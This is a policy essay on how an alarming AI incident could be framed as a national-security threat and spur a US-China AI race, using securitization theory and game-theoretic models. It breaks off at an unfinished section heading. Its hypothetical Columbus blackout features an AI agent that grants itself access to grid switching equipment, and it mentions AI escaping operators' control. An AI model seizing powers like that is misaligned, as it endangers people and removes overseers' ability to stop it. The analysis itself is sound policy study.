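# Securitization of AI: how an AI incident could set off a militarized race

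## What a warning shot is, and why one might start a race

In writing about AI safety, a warning shot is an AI event that is alarming but not catastrophic, and that could change what governments and the public do. An AI system that escaped its operators' control for a day and did some damage would count, and so might a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Definitions vary, however. *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, limits the term to a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a worse one by frightening people. It uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book. The 2026 post *Preparing for a warning shot* centers its definition on a public display of misalignment (an AI system acting on goals its makers did not intend) that stops short of ending humanity. All these definitions rest on the belief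 that people who experience the danger at a small scale will act before they face it at full scale.

Governments may well respond to an AI incident in ways that make things worse. A frightened government can treat the incident as a threat from a foreign rival and build AI faster, in secret and under state direction. Political scientists use the term securitization for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified.

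A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to build AI better than people at most cognitive tasks. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be as small as one program running on servers its owner cannot find, but Barnett and Scher use the phrase for the extreme case, in which AI disempowers humanity. An open-weight model is one whose core parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training produces) are public, so anyone can download and run it (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). A closed model stays on its company's servers. After an incident, a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight one, and may not know who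 is running it.

### The hope

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a common prediction that a limited disaster will be a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, named after the 1986 Soviet reactor accident, and will push competitors to cooperate and put safety ahead of speed. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, reports that many people assume governments will do nothing until an AI goes rogue and causes serious damage, and that many hope for such an event. The post finds this grim and unnecessary. It argues that politicians who grasped that AI threatened their own lives would treat it as they treat a possible war with a rival power. The comparison is awkward, because pessimists fear that a possible war with a rival power is what politicians will see.

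The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what a warning shot needs in order to work. The event has to happen early enough for a response to matter, and it has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to connect it with AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and it has to turn them against further AI development. A workable policy also has to be ready. The essay grades several candidate events, including AI-made pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly none will produce an adequate response.

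People can ignore a warning shot, or they can respond vigorously in the wrong direction. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives COVID-19 as an example of the first. Scientists could not rule out that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, yet research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious went on largely unhindered. Its example of the second is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organized. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares take some comfort from this, because politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But that depends on which plan officials already favor. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review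 Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a program on the model of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks. Judging by that recommendation, a ban has no comparable official sponsor in Washington.

A commenter quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to the term itself, saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a glimpse of catastrophe where another sees a minor, easily patched bug. The main point of the objection seems right to me, and it can be taken further, because people who agree that an event was frightening can still disagree about what it was a warning of.

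### From incident to race

The worry is that after an AI event, officials or the press would blame a rival state, describe the event as a threat to the nation, and, in their alarm, overestimate the rival's strength. The government would then accelerate its own AI development, and the rival would see this and do the same. The usual precedent is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which harmed nobody but set off an urgent American effort to compete.

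This sequence could stop at any step. If each of the five steps after the event had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen about one time in six. The chance of a race is somewhat higher than that, because some of the steps are optional. For example, a government can accelerate without blaming anyone, because it has learned that a rival is ahead.

It might also accelerate after reading the danger correctly. Tan's paper contains a model of why. Two countries compete to deploy an AGI worth V to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe; otherwise a catastrophe costs *each* country D. If the winner takes everything, the two can expect:

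- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them, and leading beats following whenever πV is greater than I. With made-up numbers of 1 for the cost, 100 for the catastrophe and a 50% chance of safety, each country prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 2, while a planner who cared about both countries would wait until it was worth 202. If a warning shot convinces everyone that the catastrophe would be twice as bad, the planner's threshold rises to 402 and the countries' threshold stays at 2. Evidence that a catastrophe is *likelier* has slightly more effect because it lowers π, but cutting the chance of safety from 50% to 25% only raises the countries' threshold from 2 to 4. Tan concludes that warning shots will fail to deter the race as long as the winner takes all.

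This argument assumes that the rival will deploy regardless, so a country that waits suffers the disaster anyway and gains nothing. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at RAND, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, so a warning shot that raised the perceived harm could do good. The effect of a warning shot therefore depends heavily on whether the race has already started, which people disagree about.

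### One incident, two descriptions

Imagine the power fails in Columbus, Ohio, on a January evening and stays off for eleven hours. Four people die. Investigators find that the utility had been using an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to balance the load on its network. The agent had given itself access to switching equipment and then misjudged a fault. An American firm had built the agent on an open-weight model from a Chinese company.

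National-security framing describes an event as a threat to the nation from a rival. A senator using it might say that a Chinese AI has blacked out an American city, that Americans do not know what else Chinese models are doing in their infrastructure, and that the United States had better build stronger models before Chinese ones do worse. Shared-hazard framing describes an event as a danger that rivals share and could reduce together. An engineer using it might say of the same blackout that an AI agent took powers nobody had given it and its owners could not stop it in time, that Chinese utilities use agents too, and that both countries need to know why this one acted as it did.

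The senator and the engineer can both be telling the truth. The senator emphasizes where the weights came from, while the engineer emphasizes how the agent behaved, and this leads them almost automatically to different remedies. The obvious step for the engineer is to publish the findings and send them to Beijing, which the senator would see as handing an adversary a guide to the American grid.

Either framing could be correct. If Chinese intelligence had planted a hidden instruction in the model, the senator would be right and the engineer naive. But the public will choose between the two descriptions long before anyone knows which is true. And if a rival really has used AI in an attack, the essay on existential risk predicts that the rival "will absorb the backlash", leaving little energy to think about the technology.

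The two framings also mix. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, criticizes Anthropic for tending to fuse two claims in its public case, that advanced AI needs strong safety governance and that American laboratories should keep a decisive lead over China. The stronger the evidence that AI could enable catastrophic attacks, the stronger the case for American controls on China, and the more reason China has to conclude that American laboratories are part of a national-security project. Beijing can therefore hear a speech about a shared hazard as a speech about a rival. This seems to me the most awkward problem for anyone hoping to choose the right words in advance.

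### Harm, and capability surprise

Unlike the blackout, a capability surprise harms no one but reveals what a rival can do. In July 2026 Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to within "weeks". The release did no damage, and the anxiety was about the two countries' relative positions.

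I expect surprises of this kind to feed a race more directly than accidents do. After an accident, somebody has to ask what went wrong, and the answer may be a flaw that every developer shares. When a rival releases a good model, there is no shared hazard and the question of blame hardly arises, so the first links of the chain drop out, leaving only an estimate of the rival's strength. The essay on existential risk makes a similar point about military AI, arguing that a rival matching American capabilities would strengthen the desire to lead and leave little appetite for limits on development. Many events will be of both kinds. A successful AI cyberattack, for example, does damage and also shows the attacker's skill.

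### Is there an arms race already?

In late 2026, American laboratories still build the strongest AI models, but Chinese models are close behind. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap in test scores at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* places Chinese models about four months behind, though such estimates vary a good deal with the tests used. The two industries also work differently. American companies spend heavily on plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies use fewer resources, and some of their best models are open-weight.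 The Chinese government's aims may differ too. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want to put AI to use, from chips through to applications.

The term "arms race," which newspapers and politicians often apply to AI, has a technical meaning. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more nations with comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign policies raise their military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4% or 5% a year, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. Scharre found no arms race in AI by this definition. One estimate put American defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020,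 roughly 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most of the money comes from private firms that are not building weapons.

Those spending figures are old. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. These totals evidently count different things from Scharre's $5 billion. The growth rate is well above Wallace's threshold, but his test applies to a country's total military spending, of which $1.8 billion is a very small share, and it requires the rival's spending to surge at the same time. The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology has held up better. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that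 draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could include one in military applications. They more often call it a "technology race."

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing toward superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, and China, at least in public, does not behave like a country trying to reach superintelligence first.

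Others think the contest is real and its stakes are military. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), treat AI as pivotal for national security and propose that states deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a widely read 2024 essay, urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would leave time to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would let the United States pull ahead without starting a preventive war, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety.

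However, racing means developing a technology faster and with less caution because a rival might get there first, so believing that a rival is close can do damage even if no race exists. Scharre illustrates the danger of haste with the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre fears that commanders will take the same shortcuts with military AI if they think a competitor is about to field it first.

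The dispute over whether the United States and China are in a race matters for warning shots. If both were already racing as fast as they could, a frightening incident could do little to intensify the race. Rendall and colleagues believe China is not racing now but may feel it has to if the American claim that there is a race takes hold. If they are right, mutual restraint is still possible, as in the RAND model, but a single poorly understood incident could end that possibility.

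## How an issue comes to be treated as a matter of national survival

For a frightening incident to set off a race, somebody has to convince enough of the right people that the nation's survival is at stake. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the core of the Copenhagen School of international relations, set out the standard theory of how this happens most fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how something comes to count as a threat, whereas most earlier work on security took threats as given and focused on how states should deal with them.

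Gideon Futerman, who writes about AI and existential risk, compares two ways a country might kill its neighbor's citizens. If air pollution from a coal plant kills ten of them every year, nobody expects the neighbor to bomb the plant. If a missile kills five, the neighbor might consider bombing the launch site. The comparison is a little unfair, because one missile gives people reason to expect more. Still, the number of deaths clearly does not determine which one becomes a military matter.

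### The theory, applied to a blackout

In securitization theory, a securitizing actor tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a referent object, which is whatever needs protecting. The actor asks the audience to accept extraordinary measures, meaning steps that the normal rules of politics would forbid. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that an audience's acceptance of such a claim shows only that the claim was persuasive, and that the danger may be slight or imaginary.

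In the imagined blackout in Columbus, Ohio, an AI agent misjudged a fault and four people died. The securitizing actor is the senator who blames China the next morning. She could speak for the residents of Columbus, which would probably lead to lawsuits and a state inquiry, but she makes the United States her referent object. She also has to choose the threat from three candidates: the agent, the American firm that built it, and the Chinese company whose open-weight model it ran on. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) calls the threat the "referent subject", and the separate term is useful in AI cases. By picking the Chinese company, the senator presents an engineering failure as something a rival did. Her extraordinary measures are a secret investigation and an order, issued without the usual hearings, that every utility remove Chinese models within thirty days.

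So far she has only made what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde hold that an issue "is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The move succeeds if Congress passes the order within a week, but fails if her colleagues refer the matter to the energy committee and somebody eventually fines the utility, however alarming the speech was. Nobody knows how often such moves fail. Balzacq and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied the successes, so the literature probably makes securitization look easier than it is.

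Wæver identified three conditions that help such a claim succeed, which McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, summarizes as the form of the claim, the position of the speaker and the historical resonance of the threat. The senator's claim has the right form if it presents a danger to survival and a way to escape it. As a first-term senator, she is in a weaker position than the director of the National Security Agency but a stronger one than a blogger. Resonance helps her most, because Americans have heard for years that Chinese hackers are inside their utilities, and her story fits what they already believe. The same speech about a French model would have sounded much less plausible.

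Acceptance is harder to observe than it appears in the example. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, won the vote in Parliament but never won over the public. Balzacq and colleagues use this case to distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, and they advise looking for the "enabling audience", the one that can authorize the measures. After an AI incident, that audience could be very small. A president who already holds the necessary legal powers might have to convince only a few officials, and the decision would be made before any public debate began.

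### Speeches, listeners and slow preparation

Thierry Balzacq, whose 2005 article is the basis for much of the later criticism, thinks the original theory leaves the audience's role unsettled. The theory draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes examples from the 1998 book: betting, giving a promise and naming a ship. Saying "security" could work the same way, with the audience only watching, or it could be an argument that the audience can reject, in which case the result depends on who is listening, what they remember and what else is happening at the time. Stritzel (2007) complained that the theory had produced "contradictory empirical applications" and asked for a clearer framework.

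Balzacq puts more weight on context and the audience, and this version of the theory is surely more useful for AI incidents because it explains how the same blackout could pass almost unnoticed in a quiet year but cause a crisis during a standoff over Taiwan.

McDonald argues that securitization theory is too narrow. It focuses on what powerful people say, the moment when they say it, and the threats they name. It leaves out images, such as the television pictures of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, and the daily routines of police, border guards and intelligence officers, who can make something a security matter without any speech. The theory also offers little to people who lack the standing to be heard.

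His best example is the Tampa, a cargo ship that in August 2001 had rescued more than 400 asylum-seekers trying to reach Australia by boat. The Australian government sent the navy to stop the ship, and ministers described asylum-seekers as an immediate threat to security. All the parts of the theory appeared within about two months. But the nationalist politician Pauline Hanson had campaigned against immigration since the mid-1990s, and Australia was already locking asylum-seekers in detention centers, so the speeches of 2001 completed a process that had been under way for years.

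Something similar has happened with AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. A senator who blamed China for a blackout would have years of such documents to draw on, and staff already used to thinking in their terms. If McDonald is right, anyone who waits for a dramatic speech after an AI incident will miss the earlier stages of securitization.

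Widening the theory to count images, routines and a decade of gradual change as securitization makes it hard to tell when securitization has happened, or what would show that it had not. Even the idea of extraordinary measures becomes blurry. Balzacq and colleagues cite research on airport waiting zones, which look like an exceptional policy but which governments created through ordinary laws. Vuori (2025) describes a continuing division between scholars who study what leads to securitization and those who study its consequences. Understanding how an incident could start a race requires both kinds of research.

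### An emergency, a risk, or ordinary politics

Wæver saw securitization mostly as a failure of normal politics, and he hoped that issues would return to open argument and compromise. Later scholars added a possibility between normal politics and securitization, in which officials treat an issue as a risk they have to manage indefinitely. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells set out all three treatments, and Columbus could receive any of them.

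| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem in Columbus | A hostile country's product is harming the nation | Utilities give agents powers that they cannot supervise | The regulator let cost outweigh reliability |
| The government's aim | Defend the country against the outsider | Make the grid sturdier and the agents easier to stop | Find a better balance between goods |
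| What this justifies | Secrecy and freedom from the usual rules | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |

To find out which treatment AI receives in the United States, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and news outlets. In the 2019 commission's report, militarization accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounted for 1.60% and regulation for 20.32%. Much of that gap is unsurprising, since the commission's whole job was national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also ask whether the party in power matters, but they rightly call their evidence inconclusive. The counts don't show whether any audience accepted the claims in the passages. The comparison still shows that American officials emphasized militarization in one document and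 regulation in another within four years, so neither emphasis was inevitable.

They favor the risk approach, mainly because it lets governments take AI seriously without a permanent sense of emergency, and because rivals can more easily agree on it. Much AI policy doesn't need an emergency. The 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug makers and airlines face comparable rules. But they think a system in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every AI above some level of capability would probably require securitization first.

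They also concede that managing risks forever can spread a vague, constant insecurity through public and private life. A more practical worry is that managing a risk takes time, and there might not be much if an AI system had already escaped its operators.

### When the thing to protect is humanity

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the referent object, the thing that must be protected, is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) to correct the Copenhagen School's own focus on states and similar groups. The school had this focus because states easily see one another as threats, whereas someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that facing a clear "other" strengthens a nation's sense of identity, and humanity has no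 such "other".

During the Cold War, each side claimed to defend something larger than a state but smaller than humanity, the free world or socialism, and presented the other as the threat. Macrosecuritization of this kind organizes the world's smaller conflicts into one large one. A shared danger could in principle push national rivalries into second place instead, and people who hope for a useful warning shot are in effect hoping for this.

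Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, tried to find out why the world so seldom treats something as a threat to humanity. He looked at ten attempts to have it do so: the international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, AI, the "climate emergency" and the loss of biodiversity. His abstract, reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three of them as detailed case studies: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. For each case he asked whether someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the matter had presented it as a threat to human survival and offered a way out, and whether states then did enough about it. Where they did not, he called the result macrosecuritization failure.

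According to Futerman's account of the dissertation, four of the ten attempts succeeded at least in part: those on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. In the failures, Sears found the same conflict between calls for everyone to show restraint to protect humanity and calls for strength to protect the nation. Because there is no world government, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. After 1945, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb wanted international control of it, and for a while governments took the idea seriously. But Washington and Moscow came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb, and the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, failed.

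Sears proposed that which story prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence each story's promoters have at home, and what political leaders believe about the threat. When these favor the national story, he wrote, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

The pattern is plausible, but ten cases are too few to confirm it, especially since they differ so much in what they required of governments. Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing a group of industrial chemicals, while a ban on nuclear weapons would have meant giving up the weapons the great powers relied on most, which would have been far harder however the issue was described. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) puts more weight on structure. It examines nuclear weapons and climate change and concludes that policy makers in a world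 of separate states tend to "eternalize" such dangers, in effect living with them as permanent conditions.

Claims to speak for humanity can also do harm. Hobson and Corry's (2023) response to Sears is titled *Existential security: safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a world in which governments watch everyone to catch anyone building a technology that could destroy civilization. A state that wanted to watch everyone could easily justify it as necessary for human survival.

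### Aschenbrenner's essay and Futerman's objection

AI is one of the cases whose outcome is still open, and Futerman believes Leopold Aschenbrenner pushed it in the wrong direction. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay predicts that superintelligence will determine which states hold military power, and that the American government will eventually run a project to build it. Aschenbrenner writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

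Futerman analyzed Aschenbrenner's essay using Sears's framework and counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Word counts prove little on their own, but the essay's argument also focuses on national security. Aschenbrenner says the scenario that most keeps him awake is China or another adversary stealing the weights of an AI capable of doing AI research, just as progress is about to explode, and he fears this theft more than the rapid progress itself. He does write of protecting the "free world" as well as the United States, which counts as macrosecuritization in the theory, though of the Cold War kind.

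Futerman argues that essays like Aschenbrenner's help create the situation they claim to describe, because officials who believe that survival depends on reaching superintelligence first will race even if nobody is racing against them. Experts have had this sort of influence before. Aschenbrenner likens his circle to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists who helped create the atomic bomb. Futerman replies that Teller later helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debate over missile defense in space.

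Futerman also finds Aschenbrenner's reasoning circular. Aschenbrenner briefly dismisses a pause as "clearly not the way" and gives national security as the reason, but his case for treating AI as a national-security matter depends partly on having ruled out a pause. The criticism seems fair, because an essay that recommends such a dangerous course should argue against the obvious alternative.

Aschenbrenner hopes that a lead of a year or two would allow more time for safety, perhaps six extra months at the critical point. Futerman doubts that a security establishment would ever use its lead this way, and points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed. That example is weaker than it looks, because the United States was still at war with Japan. Even so, a government that had mobilized in the belief that second place meant destruction would have to abandon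 that belief quickly, just when winning seemed closest.

Private companies have kept paying for the strongest models without a government project, which weakens another of Futerman's arguments. He supposed that AGI might cost so much that only a government project could pay for it, in which case declining to securitize AI would delay AGI considerably.

### Which replies hold

Futerman wrote that national securitization was "definitionally" dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure. One reader correctly objected that definitions cannot prove facts about the world, and Futerman admitted that he had worded the point poorly. Sears counted a case as a failure only if states did too little about the danger, so failures are dangerous by definition. But Futerman's argument also depends on national framing *causing* those failures, which is a historical claim that could be false.

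Even in this form, the claim can become circular. If a historian sees that two powers built more weapons and infers that the national story must have won, the link between framing and failure is again guaranteed. To avoid this, the historian has to establish from speeches and memoranda which story was winning before the outcome was known. Sears's three detailed studies could do that, but the seven shorter ones are more vulnerable to this circularity.

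Biological weapons are a harder problem for Futerman's argument than the definition is. Sears counts them among the partial successes, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that states first gave up these weapons out of national self-interest and negotiated the treaty afterward. The United States ended its program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. National self-interest seems to have helped make possible an agreement that protected everyone.

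The rivalry with China is real, as a defender of Aschenbrenner could point out, and this does damage Sears's explanation. Perhaps rivalry produces both the national story and the failure to cooperate, so that telling a better story would change very little. Sears partly allowed for this when he listed the distribution of power among his causes. But a real rivalry does not vindicate Aschenbrenner. The United States and the Soviet Union had a greater rivalry than Washington and Beijing have had, and they still agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and to ban biological ones. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the biological weapons ban for years, which is a good argument for inspections but a much weaker one for racing.

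As one commenter noticed, Aschenbrenner's case also rests on the premise that researchers could solve misalignment within months if they had enough of a lead. Securitization theory cannot settle whether that is true. People who believe it have a reason to want the lead, but those who doubt it will see pursuing the lead as a faster route to the same disaster.

The most practical reply came from a reader who thought that opposition to any sensible AI policy was too strong for ordinary politics, and that only national-security officials had the influence to overcome it, particularly with Republicans. Futerman answered that pessimism about one path is no reason to endorse the worst of the others, and that many useful measures don't require an emergency. The reader conceded most of Futerman's case by expecting that outreach to these officials would lead "more or less inevitably" to a Manhattan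 Project for AI.

Treating AI as a threat to the nation can still protect people elsewhere. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears terrorists with AI-designed pathogens. It might tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders and require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make people in every country safer. A state can also act sooner alone than through a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the consequences depend less on the referent object (who or what is said to be threatened) than on how officials frame the threat and what they do about it. This corrects Sears and Futerman, who both rely heavily on the choice between nation and humanity.

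A national-security framing can therefore be desirable when it treats the hazard itself as the threat, such as an engineered virus or an AI that nobody can switch off, but it becomes dangerous when it treats the rival country as the threat. One rough test is whether Americans would be glad to see China adopt the same measure. They would presumably welcome Chinese screening of DNA orders, but nobody in Washington would welcome a Chinese crash program. The senator's plan for Columbus passes only in part. Taking unexamined AI agents off the power grid would be a sensible precaution in either country. But her order covers only Chinese models, so an American model with the same flaw would stay in place, and because the investigation is secret, Chinese utilities at risk of the same failure wouldn't learn its cause.

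## Which kinds of AI incident invite a national-security framing

A foreign culprit probably does more than anything else to invite a national-security framing, especially if the culprit meant harm, because an enemy who has succeeded once may try again. The senator could blame China for the Columbus blackout because the faulty agent ran on a Chinese company's model. If it had run on an American one, she would probably have blamed the firm that built it or the utility that gave it access to the switches.

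The target matters too. An agent that ruins an online shop's inventory causes a commercial dispute, while one that disables a power grid or a naval base draws in national-security officials. The same blackout would look more like the start of an attack if it happened during a military crisis. A rival's visible success, such as the release of Kimi K3, can cause alarm without any damage. If the best defense against AI attacks is more AI, fear of those attacks becomes a reason to build AI faster.

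Some features of an incident make a national-security framing less likely. If the developer is domestic, Congress can subpoena it and victims can sue it. If no human intended the harm, there is nobody to deter. The framing is also less likely when both countries have victims. If a model caused blackouts in the United States and Chengdu on the same evening, a senator would have trouble calling it a Chinese attack, and engineers in both countries would want the same answers.

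Tan's model suggests why a foreign culprit matters so much. In the version described earlier, both countries had the same chance π of building a safe system, so the catastrophe canceled out of the comparison between leading and following. It no longer cancels if a country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. That country prefers to go first whenever

π(self) × V + (π(self) − π(rival)) × D > I

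In the earlier made-up example, the cost I was 1 and the catastrophe D was 100. If a country gives itself a 50% chance of safety and its rival 40%, the difference adds 10 to the left-hand side, so the country wants to go first even if the prize V is worth nothing. If a warning shot then convinces it that the catastrophe would cost 200, that 10 becomes 20. Tan concludes that a warning shot speeds up the race between countries that think this way. If people blamed an incident on the rival's recklessness, the gap between the two chances would widen. An accident at home could reverse the gap, and a country that gave itself 40% and its rival 50% would want to go first only if the prize were worth more than 27.5.

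### What a warning shot needs

The 2026 essay on existential risk applies its checklist for warning shots to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Some of its criteria are directly relevant to how people will frame an event, though predicting that is not its purpose.

The first things to consider are how likely an incident is and when it might happen. AI-assisted pandemics are plausible because models can already enable more people to make dangerous pathogens, and safeguards are imperfect. Their timing is a greater concern, because a severe pandemic could exhaust governments while AI development continued almost undisturbed. Attacks on infrastructure are even more likely, since hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, before capable AI agents existed. Militaries already use AI, and an estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System,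 which applies it to sensor data and targeting.

An incident is also more likely to invite a national-security framing if it is visceral, sudden and unexpected, as a pandemic would be. A cyberattack is visceral if it disrupts daily life. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, shut down after a ransomware attack in 2021, and Americans lined up for gasoline. The attacks on Ukraine's grid were more sophisticated but made little impression outside the security community. However, people have grown used to hacking, so an attack would have to be unusually severe, or use surprisingly capable AI, to shock them. People are also gradually getting used to military AI, and secrecy hides much of it. When Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian robots, the press covered it as defense-industry news.

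The next factor is attribution, which here means linking the event to AI rather than identifying who was responsible. Pandemics are hard to link to AI. Scientists still have not settled the origin of COVID-19, or even where the 1918 influenza began, and an engineered virus might carry no sign that AI had helped. An attacker could also spread the work across several models and accounts. Cyberattacks are easier to link. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the code changes showed that AI had been used.

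The event must then provoke a backlash against AI development itself, which none of the three kinds is likely to do. In a pandemic, AI would help with the response. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine laboratories arguing, after a terrorist's bioweapon attack, that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must rush ahead with AI for pandemic defense. A general who sees one drone with better software defeat ten others will want the software. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, which is a strong argument for using more of them. Cyberattacks will mostly lead people to seek AI defenses, although the essay acknowledges that patience could run out if the defenses kept failing.

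The essay's last criterion is whether a policy is ready to use. This seems to depend on the type of event, although the essay leaves it ungraded on the grounds that it mostly does not. After a Chinese cyberattack, officials could immediately turn to tighter chip controls, which already have sponsors in Congress. If an American model escaped its developer, the available policies would be newer and have fewer supporters.

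The essay claims that a foreign enemy can absorb the backlash from a cyberattack. An adversary that attacked American infrastructure would probably do so during a larger crisis, when officials have little time and the public has an obvious target for its anger. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about attention rather than on an actual case. It may also understate the effect, since people who are angry at an enemy armed with AI may want more AI of their own. The essay leaves the rating of an AI that escapes human control to future work, although that is its central worry.

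### Five kinds of incident

The table below applies the features to five kinds of incident. Its entries are reasoned predictions, because too few serious AI incidents have occurred to measure anything.

| Incident | Pulls toward a national-security framing | Pulls away from it | Likely first framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run AI cyberattack | Foreign culprit, sensitive targets, more AI as the remedy | The attackers may have used a domestic model | National security |
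| AI-assisted pathogen | Suspicion of a hostile laboratory | Victims everywhere, uncertain origin | Open, until investigators name a suspect |
| Military AI accident | Military target, perhaps close to a rival's forces | No intent, and rivals use similar systems | National security at a disputed border, a safety failure at home |
| Rival's breakthrough | Visible success, with catching up as the remedy | No victims | National security |
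| Laboratory's own model acting without authorization | Fear of losing the lead while fixing the fault | Domestic developer, no human intent | Company failure |

Where a military accident happens could decide how it is framed. If an American drone boat misread its sensors and sank a barge during tests off California, there would be an inquiry, possibly a secret one. If the same error sank a Chinese coast guard vessel near a disputed reef, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that the sinking was an accident.

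The prediction in the last row is the least certain. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that officials then signaled interest in clamping down on AI risks, until figures aligned with Silicon Valley pushed back. That fits the prediction. But even though nobody had accused a foreign state of anything, a person who attended a closed congressional briefing on Mythos told CyberScoop that members on both sides "were focused on preserving U.S. advantage in AI".

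### The espionage campaign of 2025

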